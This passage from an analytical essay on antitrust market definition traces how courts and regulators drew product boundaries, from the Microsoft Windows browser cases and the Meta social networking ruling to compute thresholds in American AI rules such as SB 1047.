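One of the practices was commingling, or putting browser code in the same files as code that Windows needed for other purposes, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. Microsoft denied doing this and said that the same code did both jobs. The government's experts disagreed. One of them, Edward Felten, described the file SHDOCVW.DLL as a bundle of separate functions, some for web browsing and some for the general user interface. A Microsoft document also labelled some of the file's functions as belonging only to Internet Explorer and others only to the Windows interface. The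 judges let Jackson's finding of commingling stand because the evidence reasonably supported it.

They also explained how a file layout could harm competition. A manufacturer that could not remove Internet Explorer had to test and support two browsers if it wanted to add Netscape's, and many did not think this was worth the cost. With fewer copies of rival browsers in use, developers had less reason to write programs that ran on those browsers instead of on Windows.

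Microsoft made general claims about the benefits of integration but gave no specific reason for mixing browser and operating system code, or for removing Internet Explorer from the Add/Remove Programs utility in Windows 98. The judges held both practices illegal. They allowed a third practice, in which Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer even for users who had chosen another browser. Microsoft explained that some features, such as the help system, relied on technology that Netscape's browser did not support, and the plaintiffs did not rebut this.

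Under the 1998 test, Microsoft needed only a plausible claim that integration brought some advantage. In 2001 the judges still said that courts should be very sceptical of claims that a product design harms competition. But once the plaintiffs had shown harm, the judges expected Microsoft to support its reasons for each design choice.

### The definitions in the 2002 judgment

The case went to a new trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. In November 2001 Microsoft settled with the federal government and nine of the states that had sued. Nine other states and the District of Columbia refused the settlement and asked for a stricter order.

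Kollar-Kotelly had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. She noted in her *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) that a judge must approve a settlement within the range of acceptable outcomes even if she would have ordered something stronger. But because the appeals court had already found Microsoft liable, she compared the terms with that court's findings. She approved the settlement on condition that the parties change a provision about her continuing powers, and it became the final judgment on November 12, 2002.

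The judgment relied on the idea of middleware, software that runs on an operating system and provides functions other programs can use. A browser is middleware if developers can write programs for it instead of for Windows. The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defines Windows and Microsoft's middleware in very different ways.

A "Windows Operating System Product" is the software code that Microsoft distributes for personal computers as Windows 2000 Professional, Windows XP Home, Windows XP Professional or their successors, including two future versions then known only by the code names "Longhorn" and "Blackcomb". Like the 1995 decree, the definition lists named products, but it also provides that the code in the product "shall be determined by Microsoft in its sole discretion".

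"Microsoft Middleware Product" starts with another list, this time of functions. It covers the functionality provided by Internet Explorer, Microsoft's Java Virtual Machine (which runs programs written in the Java language), Windows Media Player, Windows Messenger and Outlook Express, and their successors, inside Windows. For functions that Microsoft first released after the judgment and made part of Windows, there are two ways in:

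- The software is a browser, an email program, a networked audio or video player, or an instant messaging program.
- The software passes three tests. Microsoft distributes it separately from Windows, or did so in the year before a new Windows release. It does a similar job to a rival's middleware that had at least one million copies distributed in the United States in the previous year. And Microsoft sells it under a trademark of its own.

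The drafters thus defined Windows as code and the browser as a function, so the same files could belong to both. This avoided the question that had occupied the courts since 1997, whether Internet Explorer was part of Windows. Microsoft could include whatever code it liked and still have certain duties for anything that worked as a browser. The 1998 majority had refused to treat a shared function as sufficient proof that two products were the same, but in the 2002 judgment a function was enough to bring software under the rules.

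The final judgment required Microsoft to let manufacturers and users remove the icons, shortcuts and menu entries for each of its middleware products, stop the product from launching automatically in some cases, and choose a rival's program as the default. Windows could still open Microsoft's program if the rival's lacked a feature that Windows needed for valid technical reasons. Microsoft did not have to remove any code, and it could keep mixing middleware code with Windows code, although the appeals court had held this commingling illegal. The January 1998 compliance deal had similarly left the browser on the computer with its icon hidden.

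Robert Bork and Kenneth Starr, both former D.C. Circuit judges, strongly criticized the discretion clause on behalf of two trade associations whose members included competitors of Microsoft. According to eWeek, they argued that some of the duties were meaningless because Microsoft could define their scope. They were mainly concerned about the duty to disclose the interfaces that Microsoft's own middleware used to get services from Windows. If Microsoft could decide which code counted as Windows, it might be able to influence which interfaces it had to publish.

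That criticism goes too far for the five named programs and the four listed types of software. Microsoft could not escape the access duties for a browser by declaring its code part of Windows. The criticism is much stronger for new kinds of software, because Microsoft controlled two of the three tests by deciding whether to distribute a program separately and what to call it. Names made up of "Microsoft" or "Windows" and a descriptive term did not count as trademarks, so a new program called "Windows Photos" would have fallen outside the definition. An update to one of the middleware products also triggered the disclosure duty only if Microsoft identified it as a major version, using a whole number or a single digit after the decimal point (6.1, but not 6.01).

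### The states' proposal to make middleware removable

The states that refused to settle wanted manufacturers to be able to remove the code itself. Their *Proposed Final Judgment* (2002) would have barred Microsoft from "binding" its middleware to Windows unless it also offered a version of Windows without it. Binding meant including the middleware in such a way that nobody could readily remove its code without damaging the middleware or Windows. Manufacturers could have asked Microsoft to leave out any combination of middleware products, and what remained would have had to work as well as before.

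The version with fewer parts also had to cost less. The discount was the full price multiplied by the omitted product's share of that Windows version's development costs. For example, if Microsoft had spent $1 billion on a new version and $50 million of that, or 5%, on the browser, a manufacturer paying $60 for Windows would pay $57 without the browser. If Microsoft sold the omitted product separately for more than the calculated discount, the discount had to be at least the separate price.

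The two sets of definitions compare as follows:

| | Final judgment | States' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What Windows contains | Whatever code Microsoft chooses | Windows as distributed, with or without middleware |
| Middleware named at the start | Five programs | Many types of software, from browsers and media players to voice recognition, as well as Microsoft Office |
| Other middleware | Four types of program, or new software that passes three tests | Middleware that Microsoft distributes separately, or did in the previous three years, or that resembles a competitor's |
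| What others can remove | Icons, menu entries and automatic launching | The code |
| Discount for removal | None required | Based on development costs |

In *Direct Testimony of John K. Bennett, Ph.D., P.E.* (2002), Microsoft's technical expert, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, argued that nobody could build what the states wanted. Bennett compared the task to removing the square root function from a software calculator. All the calculator's functions share code, so deleting everything that square roots use would also break addition, though deleting just the square root button is easy and harms nothing else. Similarly, Windows used MSHTML.DLL to show both web pages and its help system, so removing the file would remove both.

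Bennett also objected that the states' definition of middleware was too broad. It covered software that offers services to other programs and would let them run on several operating systems if someone adapted it to those systems. Bennett identified eight core Windows files that fit, including the central part of the operating system. Windows needs all eight to run. The states replied that no manufacturer would ask to remove a part that Windows needed. Bennett answered that Microsoft would still have to design and test versions without each part, because the proposal required every version to work properly. He seems to be right, given the states' wording.

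His argument about testing relied on the number of possible versions of Windows, which is 2<sup>*n*</sup> if a manufacturer can keep or remove each of *n* parts. Two parts give four versions and ten parts give 1,024. (Bennett gave 128 versions for eight parts, but the correct number is 256.) A Microsoft vice president had told him that each version would add four to six months to testing. Microsoft had spent about $500 million and twenty months testing Windows XP.

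This argument was effective against the states' definition but weaker against removability in general. A rule that covered only the browser would produce two versions of Windows, and a rule that covered the five programs named in the final judgment would produce only 32. Bennett also acknowledged that Microsoft could not test every possible use of Windows. It tested a selection of about 10,000 hardware configurations and 2,000 applications, and could perhaps have tested a selection of Windows versions too. However, the states' expert, Andrew Appel, had said that the permitted versions should work as reliably as the existing ones. Bennett worked for Microsoft in the case, and most of his figures on testing came from its managers.

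The states pointed to Windows XP Embedded, a Microsoft product that let manufacturers of devices such as cash machines assemble a version of Windows from selected components. Bennett said this did not help them, because the tool adds any components that the selected ones depend on, whereas the states wanted to remove components that others depended on. Each assembled version also served a particular device and needed its own testing.

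On November 1, 2002, Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected most of the states' approach in *New York v. Microsoft Corp.* (2002). According to ADTmag's *Court agrees with most parts of Microsoft settlement* (2002), she found their definition of middleware "inconsonant" with how the courts had used the term when they found Microsoft liable. Some of the proposals were unrelated to the market for PC operating systems, and several would have required severe changes to Microsoft's product. She also observed that some of Microsoft's competitors seemed to want these provisions most and were likely to benefit from them.

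Her first reason is the most persuasive. Middleware lay outside the operating system market, but that cannot have been decisive on its own, because the settlement she approved also covered middleware. The courts had found that Microsoft acted illegally to stop browsers and Java from becoming rival platforms. The settlement's definition stayed fairly close to that threat, while the states' definition extended to voice recognition and calendar software. A narrower definition might still have allowed manufacturers to remove the browser's code. Massachusetts was the only state to appeal, and the D.C. Circuit upheld her decision in 2004.

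### Windows without a media player

In March 2004 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Microsoft €497 million for two abuses of its dominant position. One was supplying Windows only with Windows Media Player, a program for playing music and video, and the Commission ordered Microsoft to take the program out of Windows. The final judgment in the United States also named Windows Media Player, but only required Microsoft to let people hide it.

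The Commission treated the player as a separate product because there was separate demand for it. Companies such as RealNetworks supplied media players without selling an operating system, and many people chose those players. Microsoft also offered its player for Apple's computers. Microsoft argued that the Commission had asked the wrong question, since hardly anybody wanted an operating system without a media player.

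The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected this argument in September 2007 because it would mean that two products people use together could never be separate. Customers may want an operating system and a media player from different companies. The court accepted that separate products in a fast-moving industry can merge into one over time, but found that media players were still a separate product in May 1999, when the abuse began. It also accepted the Commission's case that the tie threatened competition. Because the player came with almost every new PC, music and video publishers had a reason to choose Microsoft's formats over those of its rivals.

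The Commission had ordered Microsoft to offer computer manufacturers and users a fully working version of Windows without the player. Microsoft could keep selling the ordinary version but could not use discounts or technical tricks to favour it. The Commission rejected Microsoft's proposed name, "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition", and the product went on sale in 2005 as Windows XP N, at the same price as the ordinary version.

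By Microsoft's count in 2006, the version of Windows without the media player had sold fewer than 2,000 copies, against more than 35 million of the ordinary version in Europe. The large PC manufacturers did not install the version without the player. The Commission had found that Windows and the player were two products, and the court later upheld that finding, but nearly every new PC still came with both. Publishers therefore had the same reason as before to choose Microsoft's formats.

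The poor sales do not prove that the Commission was wrong about separate demand. It had found demand for other companies' media players, which people could install on ordinary Windows, but it had not found that people would pay full price for Windows with a part missing. A court can use separate demand to decide how many products there are, but it needs other evidence to predict which version people will buy.

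The American states had tried to deal with this problem by requiring a discount, but the discount might have been too small to matter. If the media player had accounted for 2% of the development costs, a manufacturer paying $60 for Windows would have saved $1.20 on each computer.

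## The hypothetical monopolist test in software cases, 1982 to 2025

In the Windows cases, courts used separate demand to decide whether Microsoft was supplying one product or two. To judge a merger or a monopoly, a court must also decide which companies' products compete with each other, because market shares depend on which products are counted. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that a market consists of products that consumers find "reasonably interchangeable" for the same purposes, but it did not explain how interchangeable they had to be. The Department of Justice adopted a more precise method, the hypothetical monopolist test, in its 1982 merger guidelines. Under this test, a group of products is a market if a company that controlled all of them could profitably raise the price a little.

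### The test step by step

Economists apply the test as a loop:

1. Start with a narrow group of products, such as those that two merging companies sell.
2. Suppose that one profit-maximising company is the only present and future seller of everything in the group. Hold the terms of all other products constant.
3. Suppose it raises the price of one or more products in the group by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, and keeps it there for about a year.
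4. Estimate how many sales it would lose, either to products outside the group or because people stop buying.
5. If the price rise would pay, the group is a market. If not, add the closest substitute and go back to step 2.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Judge James Boasberg illustrates the test with pencils. If a company that controlled all pencils would charge about 5% more than the competitive price, pencils are a market. But if too many people would switch to pens at that price, pens and pencils belong in the same market.

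He treats a market as the smallest group that passes the test. The government sometimes defines markets more broadly. In *Market Definition*, a chapter of the current merger guidelines, issued in 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accept that markets can overlap. For example, a merger that put all the world's food under one company would harm competition in the markets for food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies. Overlap causes no trouble in a merger case, because harm in any one market is enough to make the merger illegal, but it would in a statute, where a company needs to know whether its product is covered.

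### Critical loss and software margins

In step 4, economists often compare the expected loss of sales with the critical loss, which is the share of sales the monopolist can lose before the price rise becomes unprofitable. Suppose the monopolist sells 1,000 licences at $100 each, and each licence costs $50 to supply. Its profit is $50,000. At $105 it earns $55 per licence, so it needs to sell about 909 to make the same profit. The critical loss is therefore about 91 sales, or 9.1%.

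The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *X* be the price rise and *M* the profit margin, both as percentages of the original price, and let *L* be the fraction of sales lost. The monopolist used to earn *M* on every sale. It now earns *M* + *X* on the fraction 1 − *L* that remains. It breaks even when:

(1 − *L*)(*M* + *X*) = *M*, which gives *L* = *X* / (*X* + *M*)

With a 5% price rise, the critical loss is 5/55, or 9.1%, at a 50% margin and 5/95, or 5.3%, at a 90% margin. Some economists make the same comparison using elasticity, the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. According to The Sling, a website on competition policy, the group is a market under this version if the actual elasticity is below the break-even elasticity. The break-even elasticity is about 1.8 at a 50% margin and 1.05 at a 90% margin.

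The formula finds the point at which a price rise leaves profits unchanged, while the test concerns the price rise that would maximise profit. The difference is usually small. If sales fall linearly as the price rises, a monopolist would choose a rise of at least *X* only if the loss of sales at *X* is no more than *X* / (2*X* + *M*). That limit is 8.3% for the 50% margin and 5.0% for the 90% margin.

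Software margins are often high because an extra copy costs almost nothing to supply. On a quick reading, the formula then points to broad markets, since losing little more than 5% of sales would make the price rise unprofitable. Merging companies like this argument because a broader market makes their combined share look smaller.

But high margins also suggest that few customers would leave if the price rose. A company that sets its own price has already weighed the sales it would lose by charging more against the extra money from those it would keep. If many customers would leave, it would not charge ten times its cost. The agencies therefore expect high margins to go with a small predicted loss as well as a small critical loss, unless the sellers are coordinating their prices.

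Standard pricing theory makes this more exact. A company that maximises its profit on one product loses about *X*/*M* of its sales when it alone raises the price by *X*. Some of those customers go to other products in the group, and a monopolist that owned the whole group would keep them. The share it keeps is the recapture rate. For similar products whose prices all rise together by 5%, the figures are:

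| Margin | Critical loss for the group | Loss if only one product's price rises | Recapture rate at which the group breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

At a 90% margin, the group is a market even if only about one in eighteen departing customers would choose another product in the group. So high margins tend to support narrow markets, contrary to what a quick reading suggests. An economist who predicts that a high-margin product would lose many sales if its price rose has to explain why its seller didn't set a lower price.

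The margin can also be hard to measure. Economists leave out development costs that don't change with one more sale, but a company that runs software on its own computers pays for processing every time someone uses it. A company that loses a customer may also lose future sales of upgrades and extra features, so the profit at stake can be larger than the profit on the first licence.

### The cellophane error

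The 1956 Supreme Court case concerned du Pont, which made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. The court found that cellophane competed with foil, waxed paper, polyethylene and other flexible wrapping materials. Du Pont had less than a fifth of that wider market, so it won.

Economists have since criticised the reasoning behind this result. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would be unprofitable, and at that point some customers will switch to products they would not have considered at a competitive price. Someone who runs the test from the monopoly price will therefore find many substitutes and wrongly conclude that there is no monopoly. Lawyers call this error the "cellophane fallacy".

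A hypothetical software company shows how large the error can be. Each licence costs $10 to supply, and the company sells 900 at $100, the most profitable price. At $105 it would sell 850, or 5.6% fewer. That exceeds the critical loss of 5.3%, so the price rise would be unprofitable and the test seems to require a wider market. Suppose instead that competition had kept the price at $40, where the same customers would buy 1,500 licences. A 5% rise to $42 would lose only 20 sales, or 1.3%, against a critical loss of 6.25%. The rise would be profitable, so the program is a market by itself when the test starts from the competitive price.

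In most merger cases the current price is a reasonable starting point, because the court wants to know whether the merger will make things worse. When the agencies suspect that a company is already dominant, the U.S. Department of Justice allows a benchmark price from a more competitive market. That benchmark is hard to set because nobody has observed that market. It is even harder to set for software, because competition cannot keep the price at the cost of one more copy for long if sellers are to recover what they spent on development.

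### Other evidence of a market

Courts often have too little data to run the test with numbers, so they also look at practical signs, which the Supreme Court listed in *Brown Shoe v. United States* (1962), a shoe company merger case. These include whether the industry treats the products as a separate line of business, and whether the products have special characteristics and uses and distinct customers, prices and production facilities.

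Under the 2023 guidelines, the hypothetical monopolist test is one of four ways to identify a market. The agencies can instead rely on the *Brown Shoe* factors, on direct evidence that the merging companies compete substantially with each other, or on direct evidence that a company has used market power. Either kind of direct evidence can be enough even if the market's boundaries are only roughly described.

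Some lawyers dislike this flexibility. Jonathan Jacobson, comparing the guidelines since 1968 in *Market Mayhem* (2026), credits the test with giving the agencies a consistent method for decades and thinks this seemed to end in 2023. In *Defining Markets* (2026), a guide to the American case law, Rooney, Owings and colleagues argue that the agencies' own description of the test undercuts the idea of four alternatives. The agencies describe it as a way to check whether a "proposed market" is too narrow, which would seem to include markets proposed from the other evidence. After the administration that wrote the guidelines left office, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that the agencies would keep using them.

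The two approaches can produce opposite results when some customers are much more loyal than others. In 2007 the organic supermarket chain Whole Foods bought a rival, Wild Oats. Judge Janice Rogers Brown of the D.C. Circuit thought a core group of shoppers who wanted everything an organic supermarket offers could form a market of their own. Judge Brett Kavanaugh disagreed because a price rise is unprofitable if enough of the less committed shoppers leave, however loyal the core group is.

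The critical loss formula illustrates his point. Suppose a seller with a 50% margin considers a 5% price rise, and 900 of its 1,000 customers would never leave. If the other 100 would leave, it would lose 10% of its sales, more than the critical loss of 9.1%, and the rise would be unprofitable. The 100 thus protect the 900, unless the seller can raise the price for the 900 alone. To do that, it must be able to tell the two groups apart and stop the 900 from buying through the 100. Software companies can often do both, because they negotiate separately with large customers and forbid them to resell their licences. The *Whole Foods* judges never agreed on a majority opinion, but later courts have often cited Brown's as if it were one.

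Bundles raise a similar problem. Depending on the circumstances, the agencies may define a market that contains only bundles, even if the separate components compete strongly with them, or one that contains both. A company that sells several programs as a package therefore can't tell from the guidelines alone which market the agencies will define.

### When the price is zero

The price version of the test does not work for free products, because a five per cent increase on a price of zero is still zero. Economists instead suppose that the monopolist makes the product slightly worse. *Quality Considerations in the Economic Analysis of Market Definition* (2025), an article from the economics consultancy Secretariat, calls this a "small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality". In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies extended their test from price rises to any worsening of terms, including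 quality, service, features and innovation.

The European Commission made a similar change in February 2024, when it replaced its 1997 market definition notice. It kept the test of a 5% to 10% price rise as a way of thinking about substitutes, but said it had no obligation to apply the test to data and could rely on other evidence. For free products, it can consider a fall in quality instead of a price rise. The new notice also gives guidance on platforms that serve several groups of users and on groups of connected digital products. When a case calls for a forecast, the Commission can consider expected changes in a market's structure, which is useful for software that may change within two years.

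The quality version also helps with products that combine several functions. Secretariat gives an abstract example, adapted here to software. Suppose one program edits photos, another edits both photos and videos, and several more edit only videos. If the photo program disappears, the maker of the combined program may be unable to raise its price, because its video customers would leave. But it could let its photo editing get worse, and customers who bought it for photos would have no alternative. The price test could miss this harm because it treats the program as a whole.

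Quality has no natural unit, so a 5% decline in an app's quality has no clear meaning. The number of ads seems the best measure, since an app's owner can count them. Facebook ran an experiment in which some users saw no ads, and they spent only 7% more time on it. If the effect is roughly proportional, 5% more ads would reduce time spent by well under 1%. That is far below the critical loss at any plausible margin, so on a literal reading of the test, Facebook would be a market by itself.

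Boasberg drew a different conclusion from the same experiment. Since users hardly mind ads, he thought more ads did not make the app significantly worse, especially as Meta had made its ads more relevant and added features. His argument is stronger, because 5% more ads is not the same as a 5% worse app. But this means the quality test can be used to frame the question, not to calculate an answer.

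### Oracle and "high function" software

In June 2003 Oracle, a maker of database and business software, launched a hostile bid for PeopleSoft. Both companies sold programs that large organisations use to manage staff and accounts. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued to stop the deal in February 2004.

The government said the relevant products were "high function" human resources and financial software, which could handle the needs of large and complicated organisations. It argued that only Oracle, PeopleSoft and the German company SAP sold such software, so the merger would reduce three competitors to two. Large customers testified that they saw no acceptable alternative to these companies. The government also had forms on which Oracle's salespeople had to justify discounts, and many of the salespeople cited PeopleSoft.

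Judge Vaughn Walker of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Oracle in September 2004. The government had adopted the label "high function" for the case, and it had no recognised meaning in the industry. The products on either side of it differed in degree. Smaller suppliers such as Lawson and Microsoft sold programs with many of the same features, and some large organisations already used them. Others hired outside companies to run their payroll or combined specialist programs from several suppliers. Walker found that the government had not shown why these alternatives were outside the market.

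He also thought the customers had answered the wrong question, because they explained which software they preferred, while the test depends on what they would do if the price went up. A company that likes Oracle best may still accept Lawson, or keep its old system for a few more years, to avoid paying 5% more. The discount forms were better evidence because they recorded actual negotiations, but they mainly showed that Oracle and PeopleSoft often competed with each other, not that nobody else could have restrained the merged company's prices.

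Individual negotiation could have helped the government's case, since a seller that sets each customer's price separately may be able to charge more to those with the fewest alternatives. But the government would have had to identify those customers by something Oracle could observe. "Large and complicated organisation" is a hard category to define, and the customers varied so much that a few witnesses could not represent the rest. The government did not appeal, and Oracle completed the purchase in January 2005 for about $10.3 billion.

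### H&R Block and digital tax software

H&R Block agreed in October 2010 to buy the maker of TaxACT for $287.5 million. Both companies sold software that people in the United States used to prepare their own tax returns. The Department of Justice sued in May 2011, arguing that "digital do-it-yourself" tax products were a market. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had about 62% of that market, H&R Block had 16% and TaxACT had 13%.

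In October 2011, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal court in Washington rejected H&R Block's proposed market, which included every way to prepare a tax return, from hiring an accountant to filling in the forms by hand. H&R Block's argument was reasonable, because everyone who uses tax software could use another method instead, and some people switch every year. Howell accepted that the methods competed to some extent, but found that the others did not compete closely enough with tax software to belong in the same market.

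The companies' own documents were the most important evidence. They showed that H&R Block and TaxACT watched each other's prices and TurboTax's when planning their own, and gave much less attention to what accountants charged. Tax software also differed plainly from the alternatives, since an accountant cost far more but took less effort, and paper forms gave no help with the calculations. TaxACT had also pushed its competitors to offer more for free by letting anyone file a basic federal return without charge.

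The government's economist had no direct measure of what customers would do if prices rose, so he used tax authority records of people who changed their filing method from one year to the next. He compared the share who stayed with digital products to the share that a critical loss calculation required, and digital software passed the test. Howell treated this as support for the documents and did not rely on it alone, because the records showed that people had switched but not why. She gave little weight to an email survey commissioned by the defence, partly because a single question asked TaxACT customers what they would do if they were unhappy with its price, functionality or quality. H&R Block gave up the purchase in November 2011.

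The tax software market was much easier to define than the business software market. Tax software had published prices and millions of similar customers, and an outsider could check the boundary of the "digital" market because taxpayers either prepare their own returns with software or use some other method. Business software had secret prices and customers with very different needs. The government's "high function" market also divided a range of similar programs, so defining it required a judgement about how much function was enough.

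### Meta and a market that moved

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. It claimed that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, purchases the FTC had allowed. The alleged market was "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The FTC left out TikTok and YouTube because it considered them entertainment.

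Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial. The statute the FTC sued under allows an injunction against a company that is violating the law or is about to. The FTC argued that lingering harm from an old violation was enough, but Boasberg required proof that Meta was a monopolist at the time of his decision. He therefore had to define the products as they were in 2025, and he did not decide whether the market the FTC alleged had existed in 2012 or even in 2020.

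By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, many of them short clips from strangers that an algorithm had chosen. Meta had added these clips, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 in response to TikTok. TikTok had added messaging and a tab for friends' videos, although people spent only about 1% of their time on TikTok in that tab. Boasberg noted that his first two opinions in the case, in 2021 and 2022, had not mentioned TikTok.

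#### What people did instead

Meta's economist John List recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone use, and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their time on Facebook or Instagram. They cut that time by about two-thirds. To see which apps were real substitutes, he compared each app's share of the freed time with its previous share of people's phone time. A ratio of 1 means the app gained time only in proportion to its previous share. For people paid to use Instagram less, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. For those paid to use Facebook less, it was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat.

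Boasberg considered this the best single piece of evidence. He also had four occasions on which an app had suddenly become unavailable:

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018 | They spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, they spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram, against no change and about 25% in a comparison group built from other countries |
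| Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021 | TikTok gained the most time and YouTube the second most, while Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025 | They used Instagram 58% or 72% more and Facebook 10% or 12% more, depending on the measurement |

Boasberg acknowledged that none of this was the hypothetical monopolist test. The test concerns a small drop in quality, whereas an outage removes an app entirely. TikTok could be the first choice of everyone who loses Instagram and still attract few people from an Instagram that was only 5% worse. List's payments were closer to a price, but $4 an hour is a large price for something that people normally use for free.

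To bridge this gap, Boasberg relied on the size of the shifts and Meta's response to them. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and accepted lower advertising revenue while people moved to the new format. A company is unlikely to spend that much to compete with a rival that takes only a few of its users. By this reasoning, the evidence for including TikTok is strong. Boasberg thought including YouTube was more debatable, since the only measured effect of YouTube on Facebook's total use came from the 2018 outage. The FTC, which had the burden of proof, offered no measurements of substitution of its own.

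#### The FTC's objections

The FTC raised the cellophane error, arguing that if Meta had already made its apps worse than they would be under competition, people would be unusually ready to leave, and TikTok would look like a closer substitute than it was. Boasberg replied that this could not explain which apps people chose, or why they moved to Meta's apps when TikTok disappeared. The FTC's main example of worse quality was the number of ads, but even removing every ad changed people's use much less than TikTok did.

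He also said that the error was a risk only if Meta was in fact a monopolist, which the FTC hadn't shown. This reply is weaker than his first two, which are enough without it. The error is dangerous because it hides a monopoly, so a court can't rule it out by pointing to the lack of other proof.

The FTC also objected that Facebook bundles several services, so it could compete with TikTok for videos while keeping its monopoly over contact with friends. The agency compared Meta to a town's only supermarket starting to sell pet food. The supermarket would then compete with pet shops, but it would keep its monopoly over groceries because nobody can buy the week's groceries at a pet shop.

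This argument depends on people using the two parts of the app for separate purposes, and Boasberg found that they didn't. People were already leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Meta introduced Reels, when they would mostly have been giving up posts from friends. When Meta gave Reels to some Instagram users and not to others, those who had it spent less time on their ordinary feed, which would not be expected if Reels and the feed served separate purposes.

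The FTC also relied on Judge Brown's opinion in *Whole Foods*, arguing that some people cared especially about their friends' posts, had no alternative, and saw more ads as a result. Meta did show different numbers of ads to different users, but Boasberg found no evidence that the number depended on how much they valued friends' posts. Facebook's new Friends tab, which contains only friends' posts, had no ads.

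A year earlier, he had accepted much the same argument when he let the case go to trial. As Rooney and colleagues point out, he described Brown as writing for the court in 2024, but only for herself in 2025. The stage of the case explains part of the change, since the FTC needed only to show a genuine dispute in 2024 and had to prove its claims at trial. But his reading of the law on market definition had changed too. In his 2024 reading, the market consisted of apps with a particular core function, and all the time people spent on them counted towards it, including time spent watching sports clips or buying a second-hand table. In 2025 he looked at what users would accept as substitutes for the apps.

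Boasberg used the *Brown Shoe* signs only as further evidence of what people would substitute. Many people in the industry saw Facebook and Instagram as different from TikTok and YouTube, but they also saw all four as competitors, and he gave this more weight.

#### The share of a disputed market

Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent on the apps in the wider market, which is too little for a monopoly. With YouTube excluded from that market, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%. American courts have rarely found a monopoly below about two-thirds, and Meta's share was falling, so Boasberg would have reached the same result even without counting YouTube.

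He preferred to measure time because most people use several of these apps and an app can show more ads the longer people use it. But watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph, so measuring time exaggerates the importance of video apps. Counting daily users gave Meta 62% of a market that excluded YouTube. He also observed that every market share is slightly wrong, because a product must be either in or out of a market, while competition is a matter of degree. Judges can correct for this by giving some weight to strong competitors just outside the market. A rule that imposes duties on a covered product usually does not allow this adjustment.

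The FTC appealed in January 2026 to the D.C. Circuit, which decided the Windows and *Whole Foods* cases. The appeal was still pending when Rooney and colleagues wrote, and they hope the court will clarify how much independent weight the *Brown Shoe* signs carry.

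## American AI rules, 2023 to 2026: from the model to its derivatives to its developer

Compute thresholds leave much less room for judgement than market definitions, because a model trained with slightly too few operations is not covered. Since 2023 the main American rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have all used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach it. Officials and legislators have used this threshold to cover different things: models, altered copies of models, files of weights, and the companies that do the training.

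### A temporary test in an executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these mainly by what they could do. A model qualified if it had been trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health.

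A company would have had to test its model, and perhaps try modifying it, before it knew whether this definition applied. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until it did, companies had to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. American AI rules thus began using compute as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but state legislators have kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

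The drafters also defined the model separately from the product around it. A model qualified even if the company supplied it with safeguards against misuse, so adding a filter or a cautious system prompt did not exclude it.

### The derivative clause in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition after critics complained that, as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover many models besides frontier ones, according to Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

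The bill's authors also had to decide who would answer for versions that other people made. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative", which could be:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that somebody had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning;
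- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

The original developer had to take reasonable care not to produce a model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The clause on other software would have prevented a dispute like the one over Windows. Microsoft had argued that its browser and Windows were a single product once joined, so the ban on tying did not apply. A company that built a covered model into an office suite could not have escaped SB 1047 this way, because the model would still have been a derivative whether the suite counted as one product or several.

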